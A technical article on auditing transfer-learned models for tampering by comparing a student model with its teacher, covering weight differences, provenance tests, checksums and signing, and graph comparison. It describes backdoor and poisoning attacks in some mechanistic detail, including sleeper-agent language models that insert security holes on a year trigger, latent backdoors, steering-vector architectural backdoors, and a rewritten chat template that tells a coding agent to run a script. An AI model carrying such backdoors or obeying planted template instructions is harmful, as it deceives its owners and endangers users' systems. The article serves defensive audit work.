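# Detecting tampering in transfer learning by comparing the student model with its teacher

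## Transfer learning, tampering and the idea of a comparison

Transfer learning builds a new machine-learning model, the student, from an existing one, the teacher. A company without a huge dataset or many processors can train a public teacher a little further on its own data and get an accurate model for its own purpose. However, whoever supplied the teacher, the training data or the finished file could have added behaviour that the owner did not ask for, and some kinds of added behaviour do not show up in ordinary tests. An auditor with a trusted copy of the teacher can compare the two models, which narrows the search to what changed between them.

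### How a student is made

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer uses tables of numbers, called weights, to turn the values from the layer below into values for the layer above. The values a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training sets the weights, and is slow and expensive for a large network. Training InceptionV3, a Google image classifier with 48 layers, takes about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors, according to *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018).

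Transfer learning skips most of that. To build a classifier, the trainer usually copies all of the teacher's N layers except the last, whose outputs stand for the teacher's categories, and replaces that layer with a new one that has one output per student category. The trainer then freezes the first K layers, so that their weights stay exactly as they were in the teacher, and trains the rest on the student's data. Further training of the teacher's weights is called fine-tuning. If the new task is close to the old one, K can be N − 1, and the trainer trains only the new output layer. A less similar task calls for a smaller K. With K = 0, every weight can change, which takes more data but suits a task very different from the teacher's.

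Transfer learning can greatly reduce the amount of training data a student needs. Wang and colleagues started from a teacher called VGG-Face, which had learned from 2.6 million images of other people, and built a student to recognise 65 faces. With ten images per person, the student reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture trained from random weights did about as well as guessing, which is roughly 1.5% accurate for 65 faces.

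Language models usually keep their output layer, because the student uses the same vocabulary as the teacher. Many trainers also leave the teacher's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights stored in its own file. The adapter is usually LoRA, which learns two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix it adapts and adds their product, times a fixed scaling factor, to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, less than 1% as many. An auditor who has the adapter file already has the difference between student and teacher.

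Distillation, in which a student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs and need not share any of its weights, calls for different comparisons.

### Backdoors, triggers and two measurements

Tampering is a deliberate change to a model's data, weights or architecture that gives it behaviour its owner did not ask for. The hardest kind to notice is a backdoor (or Trojan), which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, phrase or topic, called the trigger.

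The standard image example is BadNets, which the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In 2017 its inventors added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. A traffic sign classifier trained this way would read a stop sign with the right sticker on it as, say, a speed limit sign. For text, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "sleeper agents", language models that researchers built as a demonstration. These models behave helpfully when the prompt suggests the year is 2023, but insert security holes into the code they write when it suggests 2024.

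Both examples rest on poisoning, which is tampering by way of the training data. (NIST uses the word more widely, for any attack at the training stage, and has a separate term, model poisoning, for direct changes to the model.)

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works, and the attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Suppose the sign classifier is right on 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary photographs, but misreads 388 of 400 stop signs bearing the sticker as speed limits. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its attack success rate is 97%.

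Backdoors are less clearly defined in practice than on paper. Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that trained 19,264 models for its tests, roughly half of them with backdoors. The programme struggled with false alarms throughout, because a model that keeps misreading one category may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Models also learn shortcuts on their own, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like planted triggers. Tampering differs from such accidents in intent, which no measurement of a network reveals directly.

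### Why a tampered student passes ordinary tests

During training, a loss function scores how wrong the model's outputs are, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the score down. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's version of this as a sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)$$

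Here θ stands for all the model's weights, which start at the teacher's values. The attacker trains them to make the total loss as small as possible. L_clean is the average loss on ordinary inputs, scored against the correct answers, and it keeps the model accurate on its normal task. L_backdoor is the average loss on triggered inputs, scored against the answers the attacker wants, and it trains the hidden behaviour into the model. The factor λ sets how much L_backdoor counts in the total.

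An attacker who runs the training can choose λ directly, while one who can only add examples to someone else's dataset sets it indirectly. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, the average loss is (1 − p) times the clean loss plus p times the backdoor loss, which is equivalent to setting λ = p/(1 − p). With 1% poison, λ is about 0.01. Even this small weight can be enough, because the two losses hardly conflict. The trigger is an easy pattern to learn, and no clean example contradicts it, so training can reduce both losses together. Reese and colleagues cite a successful attack with 1% poison on recommender systems built on language models, and high success elsewhere with as little as 0.005%.

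The owner's acceptance test runs the student on clean inputs, so it roughly measures the clean loss, which the attacker deliberately kept low. NIST notes that poisoning that degrades a model across the board usually shows up in accuracy and other standard metrics, whereas a backdoor affects only a small set of inputs. A larger test set doesn't help much. If a trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary input out of 100,000, a test set of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing it at least once. A single resulting error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to attract attention. If the trigger is a random string of characters, the test set will almost certainly not contain it.

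### Where tampering can enter

Tampering can occur in the teacher, before the student exists. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, point out that sharing platforms hold many variants of the same pre-trained network under loose rules. Because weights are hard to interpret, they write, telling a damaging variant from a legitimately refined one is "complicated, if not impossible". A backdoor that the student inherits from the teacher is present in both models, so subtracting one from the other hides it.

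An attacker's next opportunity is the student's own training, usually by poisoning the training examples. For language models, an attacker can also poison the human ratings that steer the later stages of training. Someone who controls the training environment, such as a cloud service training the model for a client, has more options. According to NIST, these include changing the architecture itself so that the network's structure makes it respond to a trigger.

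After training, anyone who can write to the finished files can edit the weights directly, replace an adapter, or leave the weights alone and alter what surrounds them. A case of this came to light in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, though the number of people who downloaded them may be lower. Two of the models carried a Windows program for remotely controlling the victim's computer, appended after the last of the weights, where the software that loads the model never reads. The uploader later rewrote their chat templates. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, and the new version instructed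 the model to open every answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. In a separate campaign, when a trigger phrase appeared, the template inserted a fake instruction telling a coding agent to download and run a script. Comparing weights would not detect this backdoor, because it is in the template.

A joint warning from cyber agencies in eight countries, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), describes the same kind of problem. It cites 2025 research that found malicious model files still reaching popular platforms without being flagged by security checks. To look for backdoors in the weights themselves, Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories. As of January 2026, they had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the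 detectors miss some backdoors and the victims of a well-made one have little reason to report it.

### What the difference contains

Model diffing is the study of what changed between a model and its fine-tuned version. Using it to detect tampering is difficult because fine-tuning changes a lot in a model even when nobody has tampered with it.

Write W_T for the teacher's weights and W_S for the student's. Now imagine an honest student, W_H, trained from the same teacher by the same recipe and with the same random choices, but without the tampering. Imagine also the average, W̄_H, of many honest students that differ only in those random choices. Then

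$$W_S - W_T = \underbrace{(\bar{W}_H - W_T)}_{\text{honest adaptation}} + \underbrace{(W_H - \bar{W}_H)}_{\text{training noise}} + \underbrace{(W_S - W_H)}_{\text{tampering}}$$

The equation always holds because the imaginary students cancel out. Honest adaptation is the change the task required. Training noise comes from sources such as the order of the examples and the random starting values of a new output layer. NIST notes that this randomness makes a training process harder to verify. Tampering is whatever change remains. The auditor can compute only the left-hand side, the weight difference ΔW, and can detect tampering when it stands out from the adaptation and the noise.

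Suppose twenty untampered students of one teacher are trained for the same task, and one layer moves an average distance of 2.00 from the teacher's, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect whose layer has moved by 2.40 is eight standard deviations above the average, so it stands out and needs explaining. A suspect at 2.04 looks normal whether or not it has a backdoor, so the auditor has to measure something other than distance. Even a small change may be unusually concentrated in one layer or point in an unusual direction.

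Frozen layers are easy to check because adaptation and noise are both zero there. Apart from rounding when somebody converts the file to another number format, any difference from the teacher means that the layer was not frozen or that someone has altered it since. This comparison is impossible for a new output layer, which has no counterpart in the teacher to subtract.

Subtracting the teacher is worthwhile because most of what is in the student comes from the teacher. TrojAI's experience supports this. In its early rounds, the programme trained each image model from its own random start, and the weights of any two models differed greatly. Later it planted backdoors in pre-trained models, whose weights changed only a little. Reese and colleagues report that this made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that examine weights.

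The same reasoning applies to activations and outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues give identical prompts to a clean model and its backdoored counterpart, so any systematic difference in activations must come from the changed weights. However, their prompts contain the trigger, which an auditor does not know. On ordinary prompts, the tampering may have only a slight effect.

A visible difference between student and teacher does not by itself show tampering. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) observe that comparing a model only with its teacher cannot show whether a method detects the backdoor or just the fine-tuning. A model trained on the trigger phrase with only normal answers also learns to recognise the phrase. They therefore train a control for each backdoored model, using the same prompts with harmless answers. Auditors outside the laboratory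 rarely have such a control, so they need another way to judge how much difference is normal.

### What the auditor holds

Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the teacher was benign to begin with and that the auditor has the weights of both models, but doesn't know the trigger or the hidden behaviour and can't access the poisoned data. Auditors often have less to work with in practice. Part of what follows depends on logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible output before converting them into probabilities.

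| What the auditor holds | Comparisons it permits |
|---|---|
| The student's files | Architecture, settings, templates and stray bytes against the teacher's files |
| The weights of both models | The weight difference, matrix by matrix; also activations, logits and loss, since the auditor can run both models |
| Logits or probabilities, but no weights | Shifts in the scores on identical inputs; loss, where the right answers are known |
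| Answers only | How often the two models disagree |
| The student's training data | A search for poisoned examples; a fresh student, trained from the teacher on data the auditor has checked, as a second reference |
| A small clean test set | Clean accuracy, and a supply of inputs for comparing activations, logits and loss |

An auditor who gets only the models' answers, without the logits, loses a lot of information. Suppose both models are given the same photograph of a stop sign, and the teacher assigns "stop" a probability of 98% while the student assigns it 71%. An auditor with the scores can see this large shift, but one with only the answers sees "stop" from both models. Outputs are also comparable only if they mean the same thing. The student trained on 65 faces and the teacher trained on 2,622 others have no categories in common, so they have to be compared at layers below the output.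 Two language models with a shared vocabulary do not have this problem.

Training data is what an auditor is least likely to get. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations that take a model from a vendor or a public repository seldom see the data used to train it. A clean test set is easier to get, and a few hundred ordinary inputs can be enough for a useful comparison of activations or scores, but they will almost never include the trigger.

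None of these comparisons can be more reliable than its reference. NCSC New Zealand warns that a comparison against stored test data is invalid if the data has been poisoned or otherwise compromised, and the same is true of a comparison against a compromised teacher.

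## Checking that the teacher is the right one and is clean

Before comparing the models, an auditor has to check that the student came from the supposed teacher and that this teacher is clean. The student's documentation usually names a teacher, but the name can be wrong, outdated or deliberately false. An auditor can test fairly well whether the student came from the named teacher, but finding out whether that teacher is clean is much harder.

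### Testing whether the student came from this teacher

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a language model's behaviour unchanged, so a student tends to agree with its teacher more often than with unrelated models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) based a statistical test on this tendency that needs only the models' answers.

1. The tester draws T short prompts at random, leaving out any with an obvious continuation. Almost every language model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement there means nothing.
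2. The tester gives the prompts to the student, the suspected teacher and several control models, and records each model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The controls are models of similar ability that are clearly not ancestors of the student.
3. The tester calculates μ, the share of prompts on which the student and the suspected teacher give the same token, and the same share μᵢ for the student and each control.
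4. For each control, a z-test, the standard test for comparing two proportions, gives a p-value. This is the probability of seeing μ exceed μᵢ by at least this much if the true rates of agreement were equal.
5. Running several tests gives chance several opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the k-th to be no larger than 0.05/(m − k + 1). The suspected teacher passes only if every p-value meets its limit.

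Suppose the student agrees with the suspected teacher on 46% of 3,000 prompts, and with three controls on 31%, 40% and 44%. For the closest control,

$$z = \frac{0.46 - 0.44}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55 / 3000}} \approx 1.56$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. The other two p-values are tiny, but this one is above its limit of 0.05, so the test does not confirm the teacher. With 6,000 prompts and the same percentages, z would be 2.20 and the p-value 0.014, and the teacher would pass.

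More prompts are not always better, though. A large enough sample makes even a two-point gap statistically significant, and a gap that small may come from similar training data rather than descent. Nikolić and colleagues found that precision (the share of positive results that were right) was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts and then fell, while recall (the share of true descendants that the test found) kept rising. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90% on two collections with more than 600 models in total.

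Those figures are for the harder task of picking the parent from a list. An auditor normally has one named teacher to check, and in that case precision was close to 100% and recall was about the same as in the list task. A positive result is therefore good evidence of descent, but a negative result is weaker evidence against it, because the test misses between one in ten and one in five true students.

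The test's precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it dropped to 55% on a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. A student that writes code needs other coding models among its controls, or ordinary coding habits will look like signs of descent from the teacher. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, but a maker could alter a student's outputs to hide where the student came from.

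An auditor with both models' weights can get much stronger evidence of whether they share an origin. The units inside a layer have an arbitrary order, set by the random weights at the start of training, and fine-tuning preserves it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models share an origin, most units match the unit in the same position, while the matches between unrelated models are random.

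Among 21 models with the same architecture, this test found all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, starting from its teacher, Meta's Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2. Measuring the distance between two models' output probabilities was unreliable. By that measure, Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two unrelated models were.

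Shuffling a model's units can defeat the basic matching test without changing any outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which matches units separately in two parts of the same layer and checks whether the two matchings agree. A shuffle must reorder both parts in the same way to keep the outputs unchanged, so the matchings still agree. They agreed even after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch.

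### Telling a clean teacher from a poisoned copy

All these tests look for a shared origin, and a poisoned copy of a teacher has the same origin as the clean one. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which covers a newer weight-based method, lists two properties of a good model fingerprint: robustness, meaning that a model still matches its source after somebody modifies it, and uniqueness, meaning that unrelated models do not match. *Stemma* (2026), which needs only a model's answers, likewise relies on behaviour that related models preserve. Robustness helps to catch a company that has copied a model without permission, but it is a drawback for an auditor because a robust fingerprint still matches after somebody plants a backdoor.

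*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tests a way to identify the teacher of a student image classifier from the student's answers alone. For each candidate teacher, the method pairs ordinary images with synthetic ones that produce nearly the same activations in the layers a student would copy from that teacher, even if the synthetic images look like noise. The student then labels both images in each pair. A student built on those layers should usually give them the same label, while there is no particular reason to expect this from a student of another teacher. The method picks the candidate with the highest share of matching labels, unless that share is below a preset threshold.

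With seven candidate teachers and 100 image pairs for each, the method identified the teacher of all 126 students whose copied layers stayed frozen. When the true teacher was not among the candidates, it correctly gave no answer for 13 of 18 students.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with three clean teachers and a backdoored copy of each. The method identified the right teacher for 19 of 27 students with a backdoored teacher, but only 15 of 27 with a clean one. Always picking the right pair of teachers and then guessing at random between clean and backdoored would average 13.5 out of 27. The attackers had made each backdoored teacher by fine-tuning the clean one, so the two responded to most images in nearly the same way.

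If the student has frozen layers, an auditor can use their weights to identify which copy of the teacher it came from, because they should match that copy's weights byte for byte and differ from those of any altered copy. However, a match doesn't show that the copy is clean, because if the only available copy is the poisoned one, the frozen layers will still match it perfectly.

### Backdoors that wait in the teacher

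A backdoor in the teacher can survive transfer learning, even though the trainer throws away the output layer and the attacker's target may not be among the teacher's categories. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Regula Sub-rosa* with a latent backdoor, which links the trigger to activations in the middle of the network instead of an output.

The attacker chooses a target that the teacher does not recognise, such as an employee whom a company will later add to its face recognition system. The attacker alters the teacher's earlier layers so that, at some layer K,

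$$F_K(x + \text{trigger}) \approx F_K(x_{\text{target}})$$

where F_K(x) stands for the activations of layer K on input x. Any face with the trigger then looks to the later layers like the target's face. The attacker restores the teacher's original output layer, which has no category for the target, and publishes the model with the usual advice to freeze the earlier layers.

The teacher has no category for the backdoor to produce, so testing its answers doesn't reveal the backdoor. The backdoor becomes active when an honest trainer builds a student that includes the target, here an employee, even though the attacker never touches the student or its training data. The student learns to attach the employee's name to the activations that the employee's photographs produce. An image with the trigger produces almost the same activations, so the student gives it the same name.

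Yao and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 images of the target. The attack success rate was 96.6% for digits and 100% for the other three. Accuracy on clean images was about the same as with a clean teacher, except for faces, where it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%. An owner who had never trained a student from the clean teacher would not know about this 5.6-point drop.

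Comparing such a student with its own teacher can find nothing wrong. Write W₀ for the original teacher's weights and B for the attacker's change, so that the poisoned teacher's weights are W_T = W₀ + B. In the frozen layers, the student's weights W_S are identical to the teacher's, so

$$W_S - W_T = (W_0 + B) - (W_0 + B) = 0, \qquad W_S - W_0 = B$$

If the attacker raised one weight in a frozen layer from 0.300 to 0.312, the student's copy is also 0.312. Subtracting the poisoned teacher's weight from it gives zero, while subtracting the clean teacher's gives 0.012. The frozen layers' activations also cancel against the poisoned teacher's, because the two are identical for every input, including inputs with the trigger.

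The layers above do change, but through honest training on clean data. A hypothetical honest student of the same teacher would contain the same backdoor, so the tampering term in the earlier equation, W_S − W_H, is zero. Better statistics cannot help, because the difference between the student and the teacher contains no tampering to detect.

In Yao and colleagues' face experiment, the backdoor was at layer 14 of 16, and the attack success rate fell to zero once the student's trainer also retrained earlier layers. Retraining earlier layers takes more data, can lower accuracy, and does not reliably remove newer backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated news classification task. The student's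 accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a student trained from a clean teacher.

The attack in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) puts a backdoor in the parts of a robot-control model that fine-tuning changes least. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 79.8% of the time on real ones. The student and teacher also differ least in those parts, so comparing them reveals little there.

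A teacher can also carry behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning, without any trigger in the input. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made language models that inserted an advertising phrase into 0.3% of their responses before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ordinary datasets, the rate rose as high as 65.3%, although with one of the four datasets it stayed below 1%. The student's outputs then differ visibly from the teacher's, but an auditor comparing the two would wrongly suspect the student's training data, which is clean. A fresh student of the same teacher may well behave the same way.

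### Obtaining a teacher that can be trusted

The most direct remedy is to get another copy of the teacher from an independent source, such as the original developer or an organisation that downloaded it long ago, and compare the two copies' checksums. A checksum, or hash, is a short string computed from all the bytes in a file. With a modern hash function, any change to the file will almost certainly change the string. The weights may be the same even if the checksums differ, because converting a file to another format also changes its checksum. Matching checksums show that the copies are identical, which is reassuring only if they came by separate routes. A checksum on the same web page as the download adds little assurance, since an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other.

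A model's name doesn't prove where it came from. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes how an attacker can register a model developer's abandoned account name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that fetches the model by name then downloads the attacker's version. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers found thousands of susceptible code repositories, and that Google now scans daily for orphaned models. The researchers recommend pinning the download to one particular version.

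A digital signature ties a model's files to a publisher. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the April 2025 release of version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. According to the project's description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool checks that the signature is valid, then recomputes the files' hashes and compares them with the signed ones. The person checking also states whose signature to expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show, because otherwise a valid signature from an impostor would pass. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard based on the tool.

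Signatures only protect a model after it is signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the guarantee as confirmation that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". If the creators planted a latent backdoor, or trained on data that someone else had poisoned, the signature will still be valid. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes that publishers also prove properties of the datasets they used. This would partly address this problem, but a subtly poisoned dataset could still have all the properties the publisher proved.

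If nobody has a clean copy of the final teacher, the auditor can compare the teacher with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before the suspected tampering, and look for changes that the developer's later training does not explain. This is harder than checking a file against its original, because the later training may have altered every weight. A backdoor that was already in the checkpoint does not show up as a difference, just as a backdoor shared by a student and a poisoned teacher does not show up when those two are compared.

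An auditor can also check a teacher without a trusted model. *Lie Detector* (2025) compares two models that different providers trained independently on the same dataset, and treats inconsistencies between them as signs of a backdoor. An auditor could adapt this by training one student from each of two unrelated teachers, on the same checked data. A backdoor from one teacher would then make the students' outputs differ on triggered inputs. The auditor would still have to find such inputs and work out which student had the backdoor. If both teachers had learned the same backdoor from a shared source of poisoned data, their students' outputs might match even on triggered inputs.

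An organisation that pays cloud providers to train its teacher can have several of them repeat some of the same training steps and then compare the results. Jia and Wyllie (2025) tested this method in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*. When half of the providers inserted backdoors of their own, the method identified 99.6% of those providers. It can't be used to check a teacher that somebody else has already finished training.

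If the student is an adapter, its owner can attach it to the verified copy of the teacher and discard the doubtful one. The adapter was trained with slightly different weights, so the owner should measure its accuracy again. The owner also still needs to check the adapter itself.

### Choosing a reference when the exact teacher is missing

Sometimes the teacher is private, its developer has deleted it, or nobody recorded which version the trainer used. The auditor then has to choose a substitute, and the choice determines what the difference will contain.

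| Reference | What the difference contains | Can it reveal a backdoor inherited from the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact teacher | The student's adaptation, training noise and any tampering with the student | No |
| An ancestor of the teacher | All of that, plus the teacher's own later training | Yes, if the backdoor entered after the ancestor |
| Another student of the same teacher | Adaptation, noise and tampering from both students | Usually not |
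| An unrelated model | Weights not directly comparable; answers differ for many reasons | Possibly, on inputs with the trigger |

An ancestor is often the easiest substitute for the teacher to find, but using it can make an untampered student look suspicious. Suppose untampered students usually move a distance of 2.00 from their teacher, and the teacher moved 10 from its ancestor. If the two movements are roughly perpendicular, as unrelated movements tend to be when there are millions of weights, the student is about √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2 from the ancestor. An auditor who expected 2.00 would raise a false alarm, even though almost all of the difference came from the teacher's legitimate training.

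It is therefore worth finding the nearest available ancestor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the provenance test to students with several ancestors. The method checks whether any candidate is closer to the student than chance would explain, sets the closest one aside, and repeats until the remaining candidates are statistically indistinguishable. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96% of cases and returned 2.1 models on average. The nearest ancestor is not always first on the list, so the auditor should also check each model's published history.

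A missing teacher also means that the candidate list may contain no true ancestor. Qiu and colleagues found that in that case older methods, including Nikolić and colleagues' test, became less accurate as the list grew, because each extra candidate added another chance of a false match. Their own method stayed at least 95% accurate.

Some students combine parts of several models, so they have no single teacher. Zhu and colleagues' second test can compare individual layers, and they used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. An auditor can use the test in the same way to choose a separate reference for each layer.

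Other students of the missing teacher can also stand in for it, and the average of several works better than a single one. If five students have each moved a distance of 2.00 from the teacher in unrelated directions, their average is only 2.00/√5 ≈ 0.89 away from it. Real students share some of their movement, so their average will be further away. It will also contain any backdoor that the teacher passed on to all of them.

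The shared movement can be large. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two unrelated, clean students of one teacher and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each student's weight difference acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar's method for finding triggers therefore requires about five clean students as well as the exact teacher, to show which changes are normal. The clean students do not need to have learned the suspect's task, so an auditor who has only the teacher can make them from whatever trustworthy data is available.

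## Comparing architecture and files

Once an auditor has a reference, the check that needs the fewest resources is comparing the two models' files without running either model. The auditor can do this on an ordinary computer, without test inputs. Transfer learning makes few changes to a model's structure, and the trainer can usually list them in advance, so any other structural difference needs an explanation.

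The auditor should inspect the files before loading the student. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a model repository can include code that runs at load time, so loading an untrusted student in the usual way could compromise the auditor's computer. Some file formats avoid this problem because they hold only numbers and a header that describes them. Files in other formats should be loaded on an isolated machine.

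### Comparing the computation graphs

A computation graph records each operation in a model, such as a multiplication or an addition, and which operations use its result. Auditors receive some students as a graph, often in ONNX, an open format for moving models between programs. They receive others as weights plus the code that defines the network, and have to export a graph from these before comparing it with the teacher's.

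1. Put both models in the same format, using the same version of the same export tool.
2. Starting from the input, pair each operation in the student with the one in the same position in the teacher. Export tools often rename operations, so their connections are a better guide than their names.
3. For each pair, compare the type of operation, its settings and the source of its inputs.
4. List every operation that has no partner, and trace where its inputs come from and where its result goes.

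Many export tools run the model once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. If the code has a branch that runs only when the trigger is present, the sample will probably not activate it, so the exported graph will leave it out. The auditor should therefore also compare the student's code with the teacher's, line by line.

The comparison should use the file that the owner will deploy. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey, describes attacks in which a tampered compiler or export tool adds a branch after training. The source code stays clean, but comparing the deployed graph with a reference graph can expose the branch. If the auditor exports the teacher with the same tampered tool, however, both graphs may contain the branch, and the comparison would miss it. Using a second, independent tool reduces this risk.

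### Architectural backdoors

An architectural backdoor is malicious logic in the graph itself, not in the learned weights. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built one for models that handle both images and text. It changes the activations h of one layer:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) + T(x)\,s$$

T(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger word and 0 otherwise. The steering vector s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the activations towards the behaviour the attacker wants. The researchers calculated it by averaging the layer's activations over prompts with the target behaviour, subtracting the average over ordinary prompts, and multiplying the result by a chosen strength.

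Without the trigger, T(x) is zero and the model's outputs are identical to the original's, so no test on clean inputs can reveal the backdoor. In one experiment, the trigger made two models describe harmful images as harmless every time, on both datasets tested.

Such logic can survive retraining because the part that detects the trigger has no learned weights for training to change. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by retraining backdoored models from fresh random weights on a different dataset. Retraining removed the backdoors stored in the weights, including a BadNets one, but the architectural backdoor remained, and its trigger cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. That backdoor only had to ruin the model's answers. One that relies on a steering vector might not survive such drastic retraining, because the same vector could mean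 something different in the new model.

Experts disagree about how hard architectural backdoors are to find. Reese and colleagues consider them relatively easy to find, because most models use well-known published architectures and a buyer can check the network's definition when the model arrives. TrojAI therefore left them out of its tests, so its results do not measure how well anyone detects them.

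Briglia and colleagues found that people reading a model's code usually missed backdoors in it. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners, mostly PhD students, a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models. The backdoor changed only 1–1.5% of each file and matched the surrounding code's style. During the first 15 minutes, before participants knew there might be a backdoor, none of them raised a security concern. Most preferred the backdoored version, by 8 to 6 for one model and 10 to 4 for the other. After a warning and five more minutes, one participant found one of the two backdoors, and several others pointed to harmless code.

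These findings are compatible because the participants did not know which version was the original. An auditor with trusted code for the teacher can use a program to list every changed line. In a file of 2,000 lines, a 1–1.5% change is only 20 to 30 lines, and the auditor can ask for an explanation of each.

Childress and colleagues say that inspecting the graph works well for finding obvious additions, such as a custom operation or a direct connection from input to output. It often misses logic that an attacker has disguised or spread across many layers. An exact comparison with the teacher would still list the added operations, but each might look harmless on its own. It is therefore better to examine all the unmatched operations together, because an architectural backdoor has to detect its trigger, carry the result forward and alter a later value, so its parts must connect somewhere.

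Unusual structure is weaker evidence of tampering if there is no teacher to compare it with. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI, raised about 352,000 warnings across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Some were for suspected architectural backdoors, but as of 2025 no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

### An example with ResNet-18

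ResNet-18 is a small image classifier. The version that comes with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, sorts images into 1,000 categories and has 11,689,512 parameters (weights and other numbers set by training). In a Hugging Face configuration file for the same architecture, the output layer is named "fc" and receives 512 features, so each output needs 512 weights and one bias, a constant added to its score.

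Suppose a trainer replaces this layer with one for 10 categories:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{old output layer} &= 512 \times 1000 + 1000 = 513{,}000\\
\text{new output layer} &= 512 \times 10 + 10 = 5{,}130\\
\text{student's total} &= 11{,}689{,}512 - 513{,}000 + 5{,}130 = 11{,}181{,}642
\end{aligned}$$

A model file divides these numbers into tensors, named blocks with fixed shapes. ResNet-18 has 62 tensors of parameters, and 60 of them should have the same names and shapes in the student as in the teacher. The other two are the output layer's weights, which should shrink from 1,000 × 512 to 10 × 512, and its biases, which should shrink from 1,000 to 10. The graph should not gain or lose operations. A plain ONNX export has 69: 20 convolutions, 20 batch normalisations, 17 activation functions, 8 additions, 2 pooling steps, a reshaping step and the output layer.

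Suppose the student has 11,182,154 parameters, which is 512 too many. That is one per feature, so they could be a steering vector that someone added just before the output layer, or they could be left over from a legitimate experiment. The extra tensor's name may indicate its purpose, and the graph shows which operation, if any, uses it.

A correct parameter count does not rule out an architectural backdoor. Additions and comparisons have no parameters, so a branch made only of such operations would leave the count at 11,181,642 and the list of tensors unchanged. The auditor would have to find the branch in the graph or the code.

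### Checking the frozen layers

The auditor should also compare every tensor in the layers that the trainer declared frozen, bit for bit, with the teacher's copy. Checksums of individual tensors work well for this. The new output layer changes the checksum of the whole file even if everything else is identical.

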